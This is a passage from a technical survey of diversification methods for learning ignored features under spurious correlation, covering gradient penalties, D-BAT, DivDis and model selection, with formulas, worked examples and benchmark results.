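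The gains may be smaller partly because these datasets leave less room for improvement. The ordinary models already did far better than chance on the new places and styles, while on the collages they had ignored three of the four blocks entirely. The comparison of gradients also changed. The ResNet averages each feature over all positions in the image, so the penalty could separate heads by which features they used but not by where in the image those features appeared.

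### The objection to oracle selection

All of these "best model" scores come from oracle selection. Teney and colleagues also used the test set to choose the penalty strength λ for BAR, because they found no other reliable way to set it. On PACS, they used test accuracy to decide when to stop tuning the ResNet. They treated the ordinary heads the same way, so the comparison between the two columns is fair, but a user without test labels should expect lower scores than those in either column.

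*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* recommends that every method for benchmarks like PACS come with a rule for choosing a model. Teney and colleagues reply that learning a good model and choosing it are separate problems. They also doubt that rival methods avoid the advantage of selection on test data. Methods that fail on the test set rarely get published, so the published ones have been selected on test data too, though less visibly.

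Their strongest evidence comes from using the model that scored best on the PACS paintings, without further training, to detect horses and people in VLCS, a separate image dataset. If its success on the paintings had been luck, it should have had no advantage on the new images. Its area under the curve averaged 79.66 over the two classes, compared with 74.57 for the best ordinary head. Models chosen in the same way from sets with other regularisers scored between 73.5 and 76.3.

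The check makes pure luck less likely, but it covers only two classes, and one result in the same comparison is hard to reconcile with it. When Teney and colleagues combined their penalty with the one on output size, the best model still scored 86.1% on the paintings but only 74.51% on VLCS, no better than an ordinary head. The selection also used labelled paintings, so the check doesn't test whether a good model can be chosen without labels from outside the training styles.

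Without labels from the new setting, the obvious choice is the model that does best on held-out data from the training source, but this can fail badly. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tested this on Camelyon17, where a model must detect tumours in microscope images of tissue from hospitals that supplied no training images. They used the dot-product penalty to train 1,000 sets of 24 linear heads on fixed features. In many of the sets, the heads that did best at the new hospital were less accurate on images from the training hospitals, so choosing by accuracy at the training hospitals would have discarded them. The collages raise the same difficulty, because a model that depends on the CIFAR-10 block can hardly match the 99.7% accuracy that a digit-reading model gets on ordinary held-out collages.

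A small number of labels from the test hospital seems to be enough to choose a model. In the follow-up, Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the images from Camelyon17's test hospital, fewer than 1,000, and found that accuracy on this sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the full test set. Labels from another new hospital were less useful, because the model that did best there was usually not the best at the test hospital.

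### Perpendicular gradients without different features

As Ross and colleagues had warned, two models can satisfy a gradient penalty and still use the same feature. If the two-bit example is given a third input n, a pixel that is 0 in every real image, the models f = s + n and f = s − n have gradients (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1), whose dot product is zero. Both models still output s on every real image. Real images have many directions like n, along which they do not vary. *Agree to Disagree* suggests that the two-model test failed because gradients can differ along such directions without changing the models' predictions on real images.

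Conversely, *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) proves that two classifiers based on independent features need not have perpendicular input gradients. Suppose a camera recorded c in one pixel and the difference s − c in another. A model that outputs c would have the gradient (1, 0), while a model that outputs s would add the two pixels and have the gradient (1, 1). The squared cosine between these gradients is ½, so the penalty would push both models away from their intended features. The collages avoid this problem because each block has its own pixels.

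Teney and colleagues addressed the irrelevant directions in the follow-up. They assumed that realistic images fill only a thin surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, and penalised gradients that point away from it. For M models, the loss on each training example is

(1/M) Σ cross-entropy + (λ₁/M²) Σ cos²(∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ) + (λ₂/M) Σ ‖P(∇fᵢ) − ∇fᵢ‖²

The squared cosine replaces the dot product, so opposed gradients are no longer rewarded. If tiny random noise disturbs the input, the mutual information between two models' outputs is −½ ln(1 − cos²), which is zero only when their gradients are perpendicular. In the last term, P keeps the part of a gradient that lies along the manifold, and the term penalises the part that P removes. In the example with the empty pixel, P turns (0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0), so the penalty falls on the third component.

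Learning P requires a set of images. For the collages, Teney and colleagues used the training and test images together, without their labels, and these included every combination of the four blocks. The first stage therefore used outside information that the 2021 method did not use. They learned P either from the 24 directions in which the images varied most or with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The VAE worked better.

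An optional last step turns off both penalties and trains each model further on its own part of the image. This step assigns each pixel to the model with the largest gradient there and replaces that pixel with random values in the other models' inputs. The table shows the best model on each of the three harder blocks. The table's ceilings differ slightly from the earlier ones because the images and the network had changed.

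| Method | Models | House numbers | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 128 | 84.9 | 71.6 | 61.5 |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| Squared cosine and manifold term | 8 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| The same, with further training | 8 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 |
| Ceiling | – | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 |

Without the manifold term, the squared cosine did poorly even with 1,024 models, and pictures of the gradients showed many models relying on one or a few pixels. With the term, the models responded to whole blocks, although their design included no information about which pixels were neighbours. Four models were enough to do clearly better than chance on every block. Results worsened beyond 24 models. This matches Teney and colleagues' estimate that the collages vary in about 24 independent directions, because at most 24 gradients can be mutually perpendicular in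 a 24-dimensional space.

Much of the final accuracy came from the further training, which added 20 points on clothing. That step gives each model a separate set of pixels, so it suits collages. Like Ross and colleagues' pixel masks, however, it cannot separate features that overlap in the image.

On Camelyon17, using one of ten pretrained extractors, the follow-up raised the accuracy of the best of 12 linear heads at the test hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%. Across all ten extractors, the gain ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points and averaged about 7, and the final accuracy ranged from 64% to 84%. The choice of extractor mattered more than the penalty. NoisyStudent, a method that learns from unlabelled images, reached 86.7%.

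Teney and colleagues also ran tests on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. For yes-or-no questions with uncommon answers, the best of three models improved in accuracy from 66.5% to 72.5%. But on the full range of questions, accuracy on uncommon answers fell slightly, from 35.6% to between 33.8% and 35.2%.

### Separating the attention heads of one network

Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, applied the idea inside a single network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with several attention heads, parallel units that each combine information from the patches differently. Unlike the output heads above, attention heads normally all contribute to one prediction. Nicolicioiu and colleagues traced the gradient of the top score back through one attention head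 at a time and penalised the squared cosine between the gradients of each pair of heads, patch by patch. At test time they could also switch off every head except the one that did best on labelled out-of-distribution images.

They tested the method, DiverseViT, on the digit-and-photograph images and on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The table shows accuracy on test images without the usual pairing of digit with photograph or bird with background.

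| | Digit and photograph | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.9 | 83.4 |
| With the penalty | 62.3 | 83.9 |
| Ordinary training, best attention head only | 64.4 | 85.7 |
| With the penalty, best attention head only | 70.1 | 88.0 |

On both datasets, using labels to choose one head improved results more than the penalty alone, and combining the two worked best. Accuracy on familiar data hardly changed. The digit-and-photograph scores varied by roughly two to four points, so the penalty's gain of about five points is less certain than it looks.

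The task was also easier than the collages because the digit matched the photograph in only 90% of the training images, so the network could learn from the other 10% that the digit was sometimes wrong. Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not test complete correlation. The 2021 penalty failed under that condition on Waterbirds, in a comparison with statistically independent heads that is covered later.

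## Disagreement on unlabelled inputs: D-BAT, 2022

Gradient penalties compare models at the training points, although the aim is to make the models differ on other inputs. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues proposed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) in *Agree to Disagree*. It trains a new model to fit the training labels while contradicting an earlier model on a second, unlabelled set of inputs. On artificial images whose features were completely correlated, two models were enough to recover much of the ignored feature. On real images, the gains ranged from nothing to about 13 percentage points. The method needs suitable unlabelled inputs, and it can fail if the new model learns to recognise those inputs instead of finding a new feature.

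### Why the penalty moved to other inputs

In the two-bit example, a penalty on matching predictions cannot separate "answer c" from "answer s" on the training inputs, but it can on (0,1) and (1,0). With unlabelled examples of those two inputs, this penalty can be used instead of one on gradients. It also avoids one weakness of gradient penalties, which two models can satisfy by differing only along directions in which real images never vary.

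Pagliardini and colleagues also objected to the frozen feature extractor that Teney and colleagues shared among their heads. If simplicity bias has led the extractor to discard the complex feature, no head can recover it. For example, an extractor that reduces (c, s) to s produces the same output for (0,0) and (1,0), so every head must make the same prediction for both. D-BAT instead trains a complete network for each model, which takes more compute.

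This objection does not apply to Teney and colleagues' collage models, which had no extractor. It matters most for PACS, because they fine-tuned the extractor on the labelled training styles. The BAR extractor had learned from a much broader set of photographs, so it probably kept more features that were not needed to predict the BAR labels.

The two-model test in which the gradient penalty did poorly compared it directly with D-BAT on images that join a 0 or 1 to a 7 or 9. Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of heads with the gradient penalty on raw pixels and on a small convolutional network, using five random seeds for each. They measured accuracy on ordinary images and on images whose 0 or 1 was chosen at random. When they set the penalty to keep accuracy on ordinary images close to 100%, accuracy on the randomised images improved only marginally. When they set it to compromise between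 the two accuracies, no pair did well on either feature. D-BAT's second model scored high on both.

The heads that took raw pixels as input also failed, so a frozen extractor cannot explain the result. The comparison also favoured D-BAT, which used unlabelled images with randomly paired digits, while the gradient penalty used only the training images. Two heads is also a small number for the gradient penalty, since Teney and colleagues' published collage results started at eight heads.

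### A worst-case bound on the error

The idea of using disagreement comes from domain adaptation, the study of how a model trained on labelled data from one source performs on data from another. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, defined a distance between two sources P and Q:

disc(P, Q) = max |D_P(h, h′) − D_Q(h, h′)|

Here D_P(h, h′) is the average disagreement between models h and h′ on inputs from P, and the maximum is over all pairs of available models. Estimating this distance requires no labels, because it compares models only with each other. Mansour and colleagues proved that a model's error on P is at most the sum of its disagreement on Q with the best model for Q, this distance, and two terms that are small if one model does well on both P and Q.

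D-BAT restricts the comparison to models that fit the training data. Call this set H, and let h₁ be the first model in it. Suppose that H also contains a model h* that gives the correct label to every new input. The error of h₁ on the new inputs is then its disagreement with h*, so

error of h₁ = D_new(h₁, h*) ≤ max D_new(h₁, h₂), over all h₂ in H

The right-hand side does not depend on h*, which is unknown. To approximate the maximum, one can train h₂ to fit the training labels and to disagree with h₁ as much as possible on the new inputs. Because the maximum covers only models that fit the training data, the bound can be tighter than one that allows any pair of models.

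If h₁ answers s in the two-bit example, then "answer c" disagrees with it on both unseen inputs, so the bound on h₁'s error is 100% whichever bit determines the label. The true error is 100% if c determines the label and zero if s does. The second model therefore represents the worst case for the first and may well be the less accurate of the two.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used a similar calculation to derive a practical error bound. They trained a second, linear classifier to agree with a given classifier on the original data and disagree with it on unlabelled data from the new source. Across many image benchmarks, the tighter of their two main bounds held in 98.9% of cases, excluding networks trained specifically to hide the difference between the sources. It differed from the true error by 15 percentage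 points on average and was nearly always too high. The labels predicted by the classifier that disagrees most are thus usually far from the true labels, and D-BAT users still need a way to choose between the models.

### The agreement loss

Simply counting disagreements gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so D-BAT uses probabilities. For two classes, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the models give to class 1. The agreement loss on one unlabelled input is

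A = −log [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

with the natural logarithm. The bracket is the probability that the models' labels would differ if each model drew its label at random using its own probabilities.

| First model's probability for class 1 | Second model's probability for class 1 | Bracket | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
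| 0.5 | any value | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last row shows that an input has no effect on the second model if the first model is undecided about it. The second model minimises

cross-entropy on the training data + α · agreement loss on the disagreement data

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

For more than two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues keep the class that one of the models ranks highest and merge the others into one. If the new model gives "cow" a probability of 0.7 and the earlier model gives it 0.6, the bracketed term is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the loss is 0.78.

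Rosenfeld and Garg point out that with many classes this loss can be low even when the models agree. Suppose there are ten classes and the first model is certain of "cow". If the second gives "cow" 20% and each other class about 9%, the loss is only 0.22, but both models predict "cow". With two classes this cannot happen, because the predicted class has a probability of at least 50%. Their own loss compares the score of the first model's class with the average score of the others. It produced more disagreement on average, although D-BAT's loss did very well on some datasets.

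Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, then proved that Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is also flawed. Even with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, minimising it together with cross-entropy can fail to maximise the quantity it stands in for, the disagreement on new data minus the disagreement on the original data. They designed a loss that avoids this flaw and noted that D-BAT's loss is not guaranteed to avoid it. They tested their loss on error bounds and on detecting harmful changes in data, so it is unclear whether it would help a second model find an ignored feature.

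### Training one model after another

The derivation also allows both models to train at once, each learning to disagree with the other, but Pagliardini and colleagues found this unstable. On a two-dimensional example, joint training gave two different models, both with more complicated boundaries than the simplest rule. They wanted to keep the simplest rule because it might be the right one. D-BAT therefore trains the first model normally, freezes it, and then trains the second to disagree with it. Each further model minimises its average agreement with all the earlier ones.

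The penalty is less useful for training a third model when there are only two classes. Where the first two models confidently predict opposite classes, the third cannot disagree with both, and its average agreement loss is lowest when it gives each class a probability of 50%. The penalty then favours an uncertain model over one that has learned a new rule.

Teney and colleagues found the opposite about training order, probably because they used a different penalty. Their successive models moved to other pixels of the same digit. This changes the gradient but hardly changes the predictions, so it satisfies a gradient penalty but not D-BAT's.

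### When disagreement identifies the other feature

Pagliardini and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 uses the same two bits as the running example. The training inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), the first model relies on only one bit, and the disagreement data contain (0,1) and (1,0) equally often. Under these conditions, according to the theorem, a second model that reaches the lowest possible loss relies only on the other bit.

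To see why, suppose the first model answers s. On (0,1) it is certain of label 1, so the bracket in the agreement loss reduces to the second model's probability of label 0. On (1,0) it reduces to the second model's probability of label 1. The average loss is

−½ log P₂(label 0 on (0,1)) − ½ log P₂(label 1 on (1,0))

This is zero only if the second model answers 0 on (0,1) and 1 on (1,0). The training labels fix its answers on the other two inputs, and the only rule that fits all four is "answer c". The mixed rule "answer 1 only if both bits are 1" gives 0 on (1,0), just as "answer s" does, so its loss there is infinite.

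The proof requires the disagreement data to contain both new combinations of the features, (0,1) and (1,0). If the data contained only (0,1), "answer c" and the mixed rule would both have zero loss. The first model must also use a single feature. If it had learned "answer 1 only if both bits are 1", the second would learn "answer 1 if either bit is 1", and neither would rely on c alone. Simplicity bias makes a single-feature first model likely, at least when one feature is much easier to learn than the other. The theorem describes the best possible second model, which gradient descent may not find.

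### Results under complete correlation

Pagliardini and colleagues tested pairs of small convolutional networks on three artificial datasets. In coloured MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in training and a random colour in the test images. Each image in the other two datasets joins a 0 or 1 to a second picture, which is a coat or dress from Fashion-MNIST in one dataset and a car or truck from CIFAR-10 in the other. Both halves match the label in training, but the digit is random in the test images.

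In one setting, the disagreement data were unlabelled images from the test distribution. In the other, they came from classes absent from both training and testing. In one example of this second setting, the network was trained to distinguish cars from trucks, but its disagreement data showed digits joined to frogs, cats and other CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

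| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, test-like disagreement images | D-BAT, disagreement images from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 12.3 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |

The two results for coloured MNIST are not directly comparable, because in the second setting the networks learned only the digits 0 to 4. The digits 5 to 9, in random colours, served as disagreement data. Ordinary training reached 27.1% on this easier task.

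The gains on digit shape and clothing are far larger than choosing the better of two ordinary models could explain. The second model did less well on cars and trucks, where it reached 73.3%. Shah and colleagues' larger network reached 95.4% when it could use only the photographs, so D-BAT's second model probably left much of the feature unlearned, though its smaller network accounts for some of the gap. With frogs and cats as disagreement data, D-BAT scored only eight points above guessing.

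The test-like images do not fully meet the theorem's conditions. In the two-class datasets, the digit and the picture match in about half of these images. On those, the intended second model agrees with the first, and the penalty discourages this agreement. D-BAT still worked at this spurious ratio, and later studies tested other ratios.

The scores also depend on labels from outside the training distribution. Pagliardini and colleagues picked the better of the two models using labelled validation images in which the simple feature was random. This is more realistic than picking it using the test set.

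### Smaller and less even gains on real images

In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images and half of the test images show the bird against its usual background. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles. The networks trained on product photographs and clip art and were tested on "real-world" photographs. The table shows accuracy on these two datasets and Camelyon17 for pairs of models, with the better model chosen on labelled validation images.

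| Dataset and source of disagreement data | Ordinary, best model | D-BAT, best model | Ordinary ensemble | D-BAT ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, same distribution as the test | 86.0 | 88.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Office-Home, test style | 50.4 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| Office-Home, art images | 51.7 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Camelyon17, test hospital | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.9 | 91.9 |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 80.3 | 88.8 | 80.9 | 85.9 |

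D-BAT gives a single model almost no gain on Office-Home. The improvement on Waterbirds is clear but modest, and average accuracy doesn't show how the model did on its worst group. With larger ensembles, D-BAT kept its lead over ordinary training on both datasets. The lead was clearer on Waterbirds, which has the stronger spurious correlation.

Camelyon17 has by far the largest gain, even when the disagreement images came from a different hospital than the test images. It is also the hardest result to interpret, because the best of the six penalty strengths that Pagliardini and colleagues tried was the weakest, α = 10⁻⁶. At that strength, an unlabelled image on which both models are 90% sure of the same class adds less than two millionths to the loss. The penalty may matter late in training, when the cross-entropy is also close to zero, but it is not obvious how such a small term adds almost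 13 points.

Pagliardini and colleagues explain why a weak penalty can work better. If the disagreement images closely resemble the training images, the first model may already classify most of them correctly, and a strong penalty would force the second model to make errors.

### Telling the two datasets apart

The second model can also keep the penalty low without learning a new feature. If the disagreement images are distinguishable from the training images, the second model can copy the first model's answers on the training images and reverse them on the disagreement images. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the datasets apart is easier than learning another feature.

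Suppose each input in the two-bit example has a third bit, d, that is 0 in the training data and 1 in the disagreement data. This bit could represent a change of camera, or a change of subject from vehicles to frogs.

| Input (c, s) | d | First model: answer s | Intended second model: answer c | Shortcut: reverse s if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
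| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical, so the intended model and the shortcut have the same loss. If the disagreement data also contain (0,0) and (1,1) with d = 1, the shortcut has the lower loss, because it disagrees with the first model on those inputs too. But the shortcut is useless in practice. On test inputs with d = 1 and all four combinations of c and s equally common, it predicts c correctly only half the time. On test inputs with d = 0, it repeats the first model's predictions.

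A low agreement loss therefore does not show that the second model has found a new feature. Rosenfeld and Garg note that any two classifiers that agree on one dataset and disagree on another can be combined into a detector that predicts which dataset an input came from. If Δ is the rate of disagreement on the second dataset minus the rate on the first, the detector is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2 when both datasets are equally common. A perfect D-BAT pair has Δ = 1 and identifies every input's source, whether its second model uses c or d. Checking for the shortcut requires either testing on labelled examples with new feature combinations or examining what the second model responds to.

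This shortcut might explain the 58.0% on cars and trucks, since a frog is easy to distinguish from a vehicle. Or the features that separate cars from trucks may have no consistent value on frogs and cats, so disagreeing on those images teaches the network little. The 89.0% on clothing shows that disagreement images from other classes do not always cause failure.

According to Pagliardini and colleagues, larger networks find such shortcuts more easily and need a weaker penalty. Across their experiments, α ranged from 1 down to 10⁻⁶. To avoid collecting disagreement data, they also tried altering each training input slightly until the two models agreed as little as possible. This worked on two-dimensional points but not on images, because deep networks react to tiny pixel changes. Some alteration can nearly always make the models disagree without changing which features they use.

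### Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement can also warn users that an input is unlike the training data. If one model is sure of class 0 and the other of class 1, their average is 50% for each. Pagliardini and colleagues first tested this with pairs of networks that told handwritten zeros from ones, using the digits 2 to 9 as disagreement data. The test images mixed a zero and a one in varying proportions:

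image = t · one + (1 − t) · zero, with t between −1 and 2

At t = 0 and t = 1 the image is a normal digit, while values of t below 0 or above 1 produce images unlike either digit. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the two digits. The D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain about the images beyond the normal digits, although their level of uncertainty there varied considerably between runs. Both kinds of ensemble were about 99% accurate on normal digits.

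In a second test, ensembles of four networks learned five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as disagreement data, and then classified images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, as did networks that used dropout at test time, which averages predictions made with random neurons switched off. Most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. On the five classes they had learned, D-BAT ensembles were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92.0% for ordinary ensembles and 90.4% for dropout.

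These tests do not show that the networks used different features. The ensemble would also be uncertain if the second model detected unfamiliar images and reversed its answer on them. That shortcut ruins feature recovery, but it can help detect unfamiliar inputs if it carries over to new kinds of unfamiliar image. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a method for satellite and aerial images that uses blurred training images as disagreement data. During training, the method blurs each image with a probability of 0.3, and several heads learn to classify the clean images correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones. Blurring leaves an object and its background together, so it creates no new combination of features, but detecting unfamiliar inputs does not require one.

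## Statistically independent heads: DivDis, 2022

D-BAT rewards its second model for disagreeing with the first on every unlabelled input, including those the first classifies correctly. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee and colleagues instead train models so that one's prediction gives no information about the other's. Their method, DivDis, trains the models together as heads on a shared network, then uses a few labels to pick one. On a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background were completely correlated, the chosen head reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. On a standard benchmark of celebrity photographs, where the shortcut did not fit all the training labels, DivDis reached only 55.0%.

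### The training loss

Each image passes through one shared body, and every head turns the resulting features into probabilities for the labels. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most experiments. Each training step uses a batch of labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled target data, which come from the setting where the model will be used. The loss is

Σ (cross-entropy of each head) + λ₁ · Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ · Σ KL(Pᵢ ‖ Q)

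The first term uses the training data, and the other two use the target data. The second term sums over pairs of heads, and the third sums over single heads.

I(i, j) is the mutual information between the predictions of heads i and j, which measures how much one head's label reveals about the other's. To estimate it, DivDis multiplies the probability that head i gives to label a by the probability that head j gives to label b, and averages this product over the target batch. If P(a, b) is that average and Pᵢ(a) is the average probability that head i gives to label a, then

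I(i, j) = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (Pᵢ(a) Pⱼ(b))], summed over all pairs of labels

When the heads are independent, P(a, b) equals Pᵢ(a) Pⱼ(b), so every logarithm is zero. Any dependence makes the sum positive.

The third term, KL(Pᵢ ‖ Q), discourages heads from giving every target input the same label. Such a head would have zero mutual information with any other head because its output never varies. The term measures how far a head's average prediction Pᵢ is from an expected mix of labels Q. If Q is an even split between two classes, the term is log 2 for a constant head and zero for a head that uses each label half the time. Q can be the label mix in the training data if the target data is expected to have a similar mix. A wrong Q did little harm on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was still close to 80% with one class's expected share set to 0.1.

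DivDis trains the shared body along with the heads. The body could copy one feature into several places, as Teney and colleagues had warned for their gradient penalty. But copying does not lower the mutual information between the heads' predictions, because heads that use copies of the same feature still predict the same labels.

### Independence instead of opposition

Two heads can give opposite answers on every input and still depend on the same feature. If one head predicts "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, a second head can reverse both predictions using the background alone. Lee and colleagues therefore penalise any statistical dependence between the heads' predictions, whether the heads agree or disagree.

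In the two-bit example, suppose that all four inputs are equally common in the target data. The heads "answer c" and "answer s" then produce each of the four possible pairs of labels a quarter of the time. Each head uses each label half the time, and ¼ = ½ × ½, so their mutual information is zero. A head and its inverse produce only the pairs (0,1) and (1,0), each half the time. Their mutual information is

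½ log(½ / ¼) + ½ log(½ / ¼) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

This is the maximum for two classes, and two identical heads that answer s have it too. The table adds the two mixed rules.

| Pair of heads | Share of target inputs on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One answers c, the other answers s | ½ | 0 |
| One requires both bits to be 1, the other requires either | ½ | 0.08 |
| One answers s, the other requires both bits to be 1 | ¼ | 0.22 |
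| Both answer s | 0 | 0.69 |
| One answers s, the other its inverse | 1 | 0.69 |

Among the four rules that fit the training labels, "answer c" and "answer s" are the only pair with zero mutual information. The two mixed rules disagree just as often, but they are not independent, because whenever the stricter rule gives 1, the looser one does too. In this example, independence favours single-feature rules without assuming, as D-BAT's theorem does, that the first model already relies on a single feature. However, the 0.08 gap in mutual information may be too small to guide gradient descent reliably.

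The result depends on the mix of target inputs. If the target data contained only (0,1) and (1,0), "answer c" and "answer s" would be exact opposites there, and DivDis would give them the highest possible penalty. Later studies tested how much the mix matters.

DivDis also shares D-BAT's vulnerability to differences between the training and target data. If a head can distinguish target inputs from training inputs, it can use s to predict labels in training and assign each label a probability of 50% on every target input. Its mutual information with any other head is then zero, and its average prediction matches an even mix of labels, so it satisfies both penalties without using c.

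Lee and colleagues first tested the loss on points in a plane. The training points filled two opposite quadrants, so either coordinate predicted the label, and the target points filled all four. For about the first 100 steps, both heads learned nearly the same boundary as an ordinary network. They then separated until one used the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. The heads also separated when noise made the horizontal coordinate harder to learn. Twenty linear heads trained together covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fit the training points.

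### Three ways to pick a head

The DivDis method for choosing a head that needs the fewest labels ranks the target inputs by the total difference between the heads' predictions. A person labels the first few, and DivDis selects the head with the most correct predictions on them. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments.

With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on each disputed input. Suppose the better head is right on 90% of them. One label then picks it 90% of the time. With three labels, it wins if it is right on at least two, which has probability

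0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Five labels raise this to 99%. If the better head is right on only 60% of disputed inputs, even 15 labels identify it just 79% of the time, although a wrong choice then reduces accuracy less. The calculation also assumes that the labelled inputs are typical of the disputed ones. The most disputed inputs may not be, because they are the ones on which both heads are confident.

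The second method labels random target inputs. It allows the labelling to happen before training, but it spends labels on inputs where the heads agree. Lee and colleagues proved that the following number of random labels is enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. If two heads disagree on half of the target inputs and the better one is right on 90% of those, Δ is 0.4. For 95% confidence, the formula then gives 55 labels with two heads and 98 with 64 heads, so the number grows slowly with the number of heads. The formula is cautious. Half of the random labels fall on inputs where the heads disagree, so about six random labels should be as useful as the three labels in the example above.

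The third method needs no target labels. Grad-CAM heat maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a head's prediction, and a person who knows the task picks the head that responds to the right part. Lee and colleagues tried this on images that joined a digit to a car or truck. Heat maps for a single training image were enough to show that one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. When they used labels instead, labelling one image on which the heads disagreed was enough to pick the better head, while labelling randomly chosen images worked with 32. Heat maps are less useful when two features overlap in the image.

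### Results under complete correlation

On the digit-and-vehicle images, DivDis classified the vehicle correctly more than 75% of the time when the digit was random. Ordinary training stayed at 50%, as did Just Train Twice (JTT) and Group DRO, two methods designed for spurious features. JTT trains a network, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. Group DRO puts more weight on whichever labelled group currently has the highest loss. Without mismatched training examples, neither method has anything useful to reweight. The gap closed as Lee and colleagues mixed in more images with random pairings.

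D-BAT's second model reached 73.3% on similar images, though with a different network. Both scores are far below the 95.4% ceiling of Shah and colleagues' larger network.

Lee and colleagues also removed the exceptions from the labelled data in three standard datasets. In Waterbirds, they kept only birds on their usual backgrounds. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the attribute to predict always matched a second attribute in training. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" served as the spurious feature for contradiction. The unlabelled data still contained all combinations of label and spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

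| | Waterbirds | CelebA: open mouth | CelebA: wavy hair | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature | Background | Lipstick | High cheekbones | Negation |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary training | 7.0 | 57.0 | 71.9 | 22.8 |
| JTT | 26.5 | 51.2 | 34.0 | 40.5 |
| Group DRO | 47.1 | 59.3 | 83.7 | 39.8 |
| DivDis without the label-mix term | 77.5 | 85.9 | 62.0 | 67.6 |
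| DivDis | 82.4 | 85.6 | 67.1 | 71.5 |

The gains are large on three of these tasks, but on wavy hair DivDis did worse than ordinary training, which already scored 71.9%. The term that controls the mix of labels added about four or five points on three tasks and nothing on the fourth, so most of the improvement came from the independence penalty.

On Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with other pairs of models. An ordinary ensemble scored 34.8% on its worst group. Using target labels to choose the better of two ordinary models gave 36.0%, so the selection step alone does not explain the result. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that rerunning the published code gave 81.3% with a network pretrained on ImageNet, but 28.9% without pretraining.

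### Four labels against 128

Someone with a few labels from the target setting could also train on them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a simple way to do this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network normally, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. This keeps the features fixed and changes only their weights in the final decision.

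Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with last-layer retraining on completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, using between 4 and 128 labelled target examples. They also tried adding the same number of examples with unusual pairings to an ordinary training set. DivDis with four labels beat both alternatives with 128. Even when the examples to label were chosen at random, DivDis needed far fewer labels than the alternatives.

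The difference is plausible, because DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two trained heads, whereas retraining has to set a weight for every feature. But DivDis also used unlabelled target images, which the other two methods did not. The test therefore shows that unlabelled images can replace many labels, but not which method is better for someone who has only the labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that an ordinary network may already have learned the feature it seems to ignore. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on Waterbirds images in which bird and background always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

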